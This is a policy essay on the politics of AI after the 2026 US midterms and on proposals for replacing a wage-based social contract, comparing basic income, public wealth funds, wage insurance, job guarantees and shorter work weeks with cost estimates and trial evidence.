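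In the NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two, so the result can't separate fear of job loss from annoyance about electricity bills. WVXU found that voters in Ohio talked mainly about energy costs, along with noise, pollution, water and secrecy. Two thirds of voters in the same exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. These findings are good evidence of demand for restraint, but they don't show that voters want a different tax system or a basic income.

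AI money also went to congressional candidates on both sides of the regulation debate. Public First, funded by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and others, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favour stricter rules, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million on candidates for lighter rules, and 41 of 48 won. Its higher success rate is weak evidence of what voters want, since it backed many candidates in safe seats. Some of its winners also want regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails".

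Scott Wiener, who wrote California's developer law, won a seat in the House with Public First's help. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". Both results are consistent with AI having been the deciding issue, but voters were also choosing between parties in a year when Democrats won nearly everywhere. The sociologist Keith Durkin, who helps run the Ohio poll, warned against simple conclusions about cause.

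The local votes are the strongest sign so far of the leverage over land and permits that Holmes describes, and citizens did not need to be workers or taxpayers to use it. But companies can build abroad. Google has announced a 15-billion-dollar expansion of its data centres in Malaysia, according to the Cato Institute.

### Who has gained authority

The European Commission has gained the most legal authority, since it alone enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models. It has yet to fine anyone or restrict a model under those rules. Using these powers against American companies would also cause political problems, because Trump accuses the EU of aiming its technology laws at US firms.

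The US president has claimed much more authority over state AI laws than the law gives him. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and ordered cuts to some broadband funding for states whose laws his administration considers onerous. The White House proposed a single national standard in March 2026, and in July the FTC sought comment on a statement that federal rules can override laws like Colorado's. None of these measures is a statute, and in July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

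State legislatures have kept most of the authority to make binding AI rules in the US. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites the industry's count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. CCIA estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That is about $60 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of the average annual deficit the Congressional Budget Office projects. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how fast firms would adopt AI.

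CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, makes a better argument in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, that conflicting rules cost small companies most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, answers that a federal bill would stop states from responding to new risks for three years, and that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". One compromise under discussion in the House is Trahan's revised outline of the FRONTIER Act, which would make federal rules for the largest developers a minimum and let states keep stricter ones.

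The new Congress may pass little of this. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives Democratic majorities of 259 to 173 in the House, with a few seats unsettled, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans to pass them, and eleven to override a veto if every senator voted. Electricity is the most likely area of agreement. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that on 9 November the outgoing Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes measures to protect households from the power costs of data centres. Six states came under full Democratic control in the election, and Lau and colleagues expect states to move faster than Congress.

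AI companies still make the decisions that matter most for the pace of AI, such as what to train, how much to spend and when to release a model. Under the White House accord, they also choose and pay the auditors who check them. Companies also hire the accountants who audit them, but accountants work under legal standards and can lose their licences. Bill Wright, who handles government relations at the data storage company Everpure, told MeriTalk that auditors would need records of what data went into a model, how the model changed and what it did after release. The accord gives auditors no legal right to those records.

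## Proposals for a new social contract

AI companies, campaign groups and economists have published many proposals for repairing or replacing a social contract built on wages. They include cash payments, public ownership of AI companies, insurance against falling pay, guaranteed jobs, shorter working weeks, public computing power and a formal say for workers. Most would act on the loops that shrink spending, tax revenue or citizens' influence. Hardly any would slow the loops in which AI improves itself or its revenue funds more machines. Companies that profit from those two loops wrote several of the best-known proposals.

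### What the AI companies propose

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) evaluates eleven policies for an economy transformed by artificial general intelligence (AGI) on four criteria: welfare, agency, durability and feasibility. Agency is whether people keep democratic power, and durability is whether a policy would still work if AI had a much larger or smaller effect than expected. Retraining, for example, is feasible now but would do little in an economy with few jobs. A very large public fund could last but would be hard to set up. Jacobs and Imas work at Google DeepMind. The DeepMind Institute, which published the essay, says its pieces reflect their authors' ideas and are not Google's official view.

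A separate Google DeepMind paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses 24 measures in conditions ranging from mild disruption to an economy that needs no human work. Its top recommendation, which it calls a "least regret" strategy, is a negative income tax (a payment to people on low incomes that shrinks as they earn more) supported by targeted industrial policy. An automated multi-agent system scored the measures, so the result is closer to a structured opinion than to evidence that they work.

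In April 2026, OpenAI published its own plan, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*. OpenAI calls the ideas "early and exploratory" and offers research grants of up to 100,000 dollars to people who develop them. According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, the plan includes a Public Wealth Fund that would pay returns directly to citizens, higher taxes on large capital gains, and trials of a 32-hour week at full pay. OpenAI names itself among the few firms that might otherwise capture most of the gains from AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, reads the plan as marketing by a company preparing to sell shares to the public. That motive does not make the ideas wrong, but a fund that held AI shares would give every citizen a financial reason to want OpenAI to do well.

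Anthropic has gone further in saying when each measure should begin. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) listed nine ideas from outside researchers without endorsing them. In its Economic Policy Framework, Anthropic (2026) ties its own recommendations to the US unemployment rate:

| Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that keep staff |
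| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, payments to people whose benefits run out, rules that slow job losses |
| Above past peaks | Long-term income support, with basic income and public wealth funds as candidates |

The unemployment rate could be a poor trigger, because it barely changes when firms do not hire young people, who then take worse jobs or stop looking for work. Anthropic also recommends watching wages, underemployment and labour's share of income, but sets no thresholds for them.

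Anthropic also accepts that taxes on tokens or computing power are worth studying, even though they would reduce its revenue. It wants any rules that slow job losses to cover every firm, because a company that slowed down alone would lose business to rivals. It does not yet advocate any specific new tax or redistribution scheme for the worst case, in which AI companies would owe the most.

Campaign groups put more weight on workers' rights and public services. The Economic Security Project's *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition* (2026) proposes an income floor for displaced workers, health insurance that does not depend on an employer, and limits on AI surveillance at work. It also endorses principles from the trade-union federation AFL-CIO and the campaign group TechEquity. The Economic Security Project has an interest too, because it has campaigned for cash payments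 since 2016. It says employers should not use such payments to justify replacing people or to exclude workers from decisions about AI.

### Cash payments

A negative income tax might guarantee 10,000 dollars a year and reduce the payment by 50 cents for each dollar earned. Someone who earns 8,000 dollars would get 6,000, and payments would stop at earnings of 20,000. A basic income would pay everyone the full 10,000, and the tax system would recover it from people who are better off.

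Paying each of the roughly 270 million US adults $10,000 a year would cost $2.7 trillion a year, slightly more than the average federal deficit the CBO projects. A consumption tax of about 13 percent would cover it. Adults would then receive more than they paid in tax if they spent less than roughly $75,000 a year, and would lose money if they spent more.

Both schemes would support spending during mass layoffs, but neither would replace much of a good salary. A person who lost a 50,000-dollar salary would get back 20 percent of it from the negative income tax. In the earlier example, each dollar of lost sales cut the next round of spending by 68 cents. That figure would drop to about 58 cents if the government borrowed to replace a fifth of lost wages, but would stay at 68 cents with a fixed basic income.

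Unemployment insurance helps well-paid workers more because it depends on past pay. Anthropic proposes making extensions automatic, and cites research finding that longer benefits did little to discourage job searches during the Great Recession and the pandemic. Speed matters if, as AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* claims, up to 90 percent of automation-related job losses occur in the first year of recessions. But the Economic Security Project points out that most unemployed Americans may not apply for benefits.

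Economists have tested both kinds of cash payment. Between 1968 and 1982, the US government ran four experiments with a negative income tax. Husbands in families that got the payments worked about two weeks less a year than husbands in similar families that didn't, and wives and single mothers worked about three weeks less. Some families also under-reported their earnings to get larger payments, so the actual drop in work was smaller than the measured one.

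The research group OpenResearch, whose funders include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ran a more recent trial. From 2020 to 2023, it gave 1,000 dollars a month to 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois, chosen by lottery, and 50 dollars a month to 2,000 similar adults. According to the first results, people with the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours a week less and earned about 1,500 dollars a year less, not counting the payments. Each extra dollar of payment therefore reduced their own earnings by about 13 cents. Their stress fell in the first year, but that improvement had faded by the second.

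These trials of cash payments lasted only a few years and reached a small part of the population, in an economy with plenty of jobs. They cannot show what landlords would charge if every tenant had the money, or how people would live if there were no jobs to return to. The usual objection to cash payments is that people work fewer hours, but a small drop would matter much less if AI could do most of the work.

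Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, doubts that AI requires any new policy instrument. At any time, most Americans, including children, pensioners and full-time carers, have no job, and governments already support many of them through pensions, schools and benefits. Bruenig argues that productive technologies make these programmes easier to afford. That is true of the economy as a whole, but the government can fund the programmes from the extra output only if it can tax the people who receive it.

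### Public stakes in AI companies

Rajan (2026) writes in *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* that Sam Altman once favoured basic income but now prefers "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates". Elon Musk still favours federal cheques. Unlike a cheque, a share grows in value as the company does.

OpenAI's plan does not specify who would pay for the Public Wealth Fund. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* later reported that the company had discussed donating 1 to 5 percent of its shares to start such a fund. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that President Trump answered "I might" when asked whether the government might take stakes in the two companies. A source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not held such talks.

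In *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, Hill and Menke describe a wider version of Altman's plan, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI would each give up a 5 percent stake. Hill and Menke value the combined stakes at about 800 billion dollars, which implies that the six companies are worth about 16 trillion. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50 percent tax on AI companies, payable in shares.

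A fund that pays out about 4 percent a year can usually keep its value after inflation. To give each US adult 10,000 dollars a year at that rate, a fund would need 67.5 trillion dollars, roughly the combined value of all companies listed on US stock exchanges at the end of 2025. The table applies the same payout rate to stakes in the six companies.

| Public stake in the six companies | Size of the fund | Yearly payment per adult |
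|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8 trillion dollars | 120 dollars |
| 50% | 8 trillion dollars | 1,190 dollars |
| 100% | 16 trillion dollars | 2,370 dollars |
| 50%, if the companies were worth 8.4 times as much | 67.5 trillion dollars | 10,000 dollars |

A 5 percent stake in OpenAI alone, at the 1.4 trillion dollar valuation it is seeking, would pay each adult about 10 dollars a year. If 5 percent stakes in all six companies grew by 10 percent a year before payouts, the annual payment would take about 80 years to reach 10,000 dollars, even ignoring inflation.

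Hill and Menke understand Altman's version as a fund that the government would use up. If the Treasury sold a tenth of the original shares each year while the rest rose 10 percent a year in value, it would collect about 1.4 trillion dollars over ten years, or about 520 dollars per adult per year, and then have nothing left. They would prefer a permanent fund.

A fund on this scale makes sense only if AI makes the companies in the fund far more valuable. People would also need the fund most in that case, which is the best argument for shares over a fixed sum. If AI disappoints, the payments stay small, but fewer people will have lost their jobs.

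### Alaska and Norway

Alaska's Permanent Fund invests part of the state's oil income and has paid a dividend every year since 1982. Residents, including children, usually get between 1,000 and 2,000 dollars. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose employment had followed a similar path before the dividend. They found no effect on total employment, but the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Marinescu has since joined Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. Because the whole state gets the dividend, the estimates include the effect of extra spending in local shops, which small trials miss. But the payment is about a tenth to a fifth of the 10,000 dollars in the fund example.

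The dividend has also proved easy to cut. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it, roughly 1,000 dollars per person, to help close a budget gap. The next year the state's supreme court ruled that legislators decide the amount each year, regardless of the formula in the law. The cut happened even though Alaskans still had their votes, their courts and a fund worth tens of billions of dollars.

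Norway's fund is worth 2.2 trillion dollars, according to Hill and Menke, and its investment returns now contribute more to the national budget than oil does. The government aims to spend about 3 percent of the fund a year, or about 12,000 dollars per resident. That money goes into the general budget, which pays for services such as hospitals, schools and pensions, and residents receive no direct payments. Norway built the fund through years of high oil taxes and a state-owned oil company, and it has fewer than 6 million people to share it. Its example does not show how to acquire a large stake in private AI companies.

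### Who controls the shares

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) compare these proposals by how much control they give citizens over the machines that earn the income. With a basic income, citizens can only vote for the politicians who tax and regulate the owners. With a public fund, the state can also vote as a shareholder and collect dividends wherever the company moves. If citizens own shares personally, they can vote as shareholders and collect dividends themselves, without going through the state. Trammell and Ho also consider giving each citizen a device that could shut down part of the machinery, as a substitute for the strike.

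Trammell and Ho give three reasons for the state to hand out shares instead of a basic income that people could use to buy them. People may save too little because they expect to earn wages or trust the state to keep paying. Wide ownership also protects everyone from a few very rich owners, so each person has too little reason to pay for that protection alone. And a large fund can invest more cheaply and vote its shares as a block.

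Ownership need not bring control, however. In 2025 the US government paid 8.9 billion dollars for about 9.9 percent of the chip maker Intel and received no seat on its board. A similar stake in OpenAI would give the government money but no say in which models the company releases. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) also raises a conflict of interest, because the government would be regulating a company whose share price it wants to rise. Voters who lived on AI dividends could have the same conflict.

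The US already has a small version of personal ownership. Under the 2025 tax law, the government puts 1,000 dollars into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. Anthropic would extend such accounts to all working-age adults, beginning with young people and workers in exposed jobs, and would let AI companies contribute shares. At 10 percent a year, 1,000 dollars becomes about 1,330 after three years and 5,560 after 18, so starting early matters. Anthropic concedes that the accounts would not cushion job losses that come soon.

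### Insurance, guaranteed jobs and shorter weeks

Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. A US scheme for older workers displaced by trade paid half the difference between the old and new wage, up to 10,000 dollars over two years. Someone who went from 48,000 dollars to 36,000 would get 6,000 in the first year and 4,000 in the second. Anthropic cites US evidence that the scheme got enough people back to work for lower unemployment benefits and higher tax revenue to cover its cost. It also cites less encouraging evidence from Canada and Germany. The US scheme has been closed to new groups of workers since 2022. Wage insurance helps only if there are jobs to take, so it suits an economy with moderate disruption.

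Anthropic's 2025 list also includes a programme to retrain and support people displaced by AI, at about 700 million dollars a year, close to the cost of the old trade programme. If AI raised unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point, or 170,000 people, that budget would provide about 4,100 dollars for each of them. If AI raised unemployment from 5 to 10 percent, the amount would fall to about 80 dollars each. The proposal lets the budget grow with job losses, which is essential on these numbers.

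A job guarantee would offer public work to anyone who wanted it. At an assumed 40,000 dollars per job, employing the extra 8.5 million people in the 10 percent case would cost 340 billion dollars a year. In a trial that began in 2020 in the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl, the public employment service offered paid work to every long-term unemployed resident. Participants became happier and more secure, at roughly the same yearly cost per person as keeping them on benefits. But the trial involved only a few dozen people, and finding useful work and competent supervisors for millions would be far harder. Anthropic proposes a narrower policy of spending part of any AI surplus on care, teaching and other work with staff shortages.

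OpenAI proposes that employers and unions test a 32-hour week and keep it if output holds up. Going from 40 to 32 hours at the same pay raises the cost of each hour by 25 percent, so output per hour must rise by 25 percent to compensate. If it does, existing staff get the whole gain as free time and the firm has no reason to hire anyone. The Economic Security Project suggests that a four-day week could spread the remaining work among more people, but firms would need more staff to maintain output only if output per hour rose by less than 25 percent. In a British trial in 2022, 56 of 61 companies continued with shorter hours after six months, but all 61 had volunteered. When France cut its standard week from 40 to 39 hours in 1982 and kept monthly pay unchanged for low earners, workers who had been on 40 hours became more likely to lose their jobs.

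### Computing power and representation

Public computing power would let universities, small firms and governments develop AI without depending on a few companies. The US National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024, gives selected researchers access to computers and data. Its planners asked for 2.6 billion dollars over six years. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest one year's share of that amount about every five hours in 2026. California's 2025 law on AI developers includes a public cloud service called CalCompute, but the legislature still has to fund it.

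MPost's *AGI Is Here, And The Clock Is Ticking* describes OpenAI's "Right to AI" as access to models, for instance through schools and libraries. That could help a small business or a pupil, but the company that runs the model would still decide what the model can do and what access costs. If public bodies paid for access, they would become OpenAI's customers.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI also wants employees to have a formal role in deciding how their workplace uses AI. German law already gives workers such rights, including half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 employees, though the chair, whom shareholders can choose, breaks ties. A German reform made it possible to test the effects of a smaller share of seats. Stock corporations founded before August 1994 had to give workers a third of board seats, while small ones founded later did not. Simon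 Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining found that companies with worker seats invested more and outsourced less, but did not pay higher wages, and a larger share of their income went to capital. Board seats may therefore change how a firm introduces machines without stopping income from moving to the machines' owners.

### The proposals compared

None of the measures in the table does everything the social contract does. The costs are rough figures for the US.

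| Proposal | Loop it would weaken | Cost | What someone must administer | Who holds power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income of 10,000 dollars | Spending | 2.7 trillion a year before tax | List of residents, payments | Legislators | Small trials |
| Negative income tax | Spending | Much less, rising with job losses | Current records of earnings | Legislators | Four US trials |
| Public wealth fund | Wage taxes | 67.5 trillion once, to pay 10,000 a year | Investments, shareholder votes | Government and fund managers | Exists for oil, only proposed for AI |
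| Personal investment accounts | Citizens' leverage | 270 billion once, for 1,000 each | An account per adult | Citizens, if the shares carry votes | US law for newborns |
| Wage insurance | Spending | Up to 10,000 per claimant | Records of old and new pay | Legislators | Tried in the US, closed to new groups |
| Job guarantee | Spending and wage taxes | 340 billion a year at 10% unemployment | Millions of jobs | Agencies that choose the work | Local trials |
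| 32-hour week at full pay | Spending, only if firms hire | 25% more per hour for employers | Rules on hours | Employers and unions | Voluntary trials |
| Public computing power | Citizens' leverage | About 0.4 billion a year as planned | Data centres, applications | Officials who allocate access | US pilot, California law |
| Worker seats on boards | Citizens' leverage | Small | Workplace elections | Workers and shareholders | Law in Germany |

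Cash payments reach people fastest but depend most on the goodwill of whoever controls the budget. Personal shares are harder to take away, but building them up takes decades. A government could pay cash first and gradually replace it with shares, though it would have to fund both for a time.

### Acting early or late

Early action could discourage useful investment. Nicastro (2026), in *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, cites research that links higher corporate taxes to less research and fewer patents, and argues that a government with underfunded pension plans should not manage still more capital. A fund that received donated shares would avoid much of the objection about taxes, though investors would expect lower returns from future companies if they thought donations would become compulsory. Tax credits for keeping staff can also keep unproductive firms in business.

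Some preparation is useful whether or not AI causes mass unemployment. Replacing the old computer systems that hampered US unemployment offices in the pandemic would help in an ordinary recession and would not slow AI adoption. Legislators could also pass a benefit now but have it start only when agreed indicators worsen, so they would not have to guess how fast AI will spread.

Delaying redistribution gives the companies and investors who gain from AI more money to oppose it. The day after the November 2026 midterms, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, called for enforceable safety standards and new forms of employee ownership. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, replied that his agenda did too little to stop the gains from concentrating in technology companies, according to Jolyen, in *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead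 of 2028 U.S. Election*. OpenAI opposed a California safety bill in 2024 but later supported several state measures. A company's support for a general principle therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will accept a particular law.

The oil funds suggest that a state can start late and still succeed if it already has a claim on the income. Alaskans voted to create their fund in 1976, a year before oil began to flow through the state's main pipeline, when few people yet depended on the money. Norway passed its fund law in 1990, about two decades after finding oil, but by then it already taxed oil profits heavily and owned a large share of the industry. The US has no comparable claim on AI profits, so delay would do it more harm than it did Norway.
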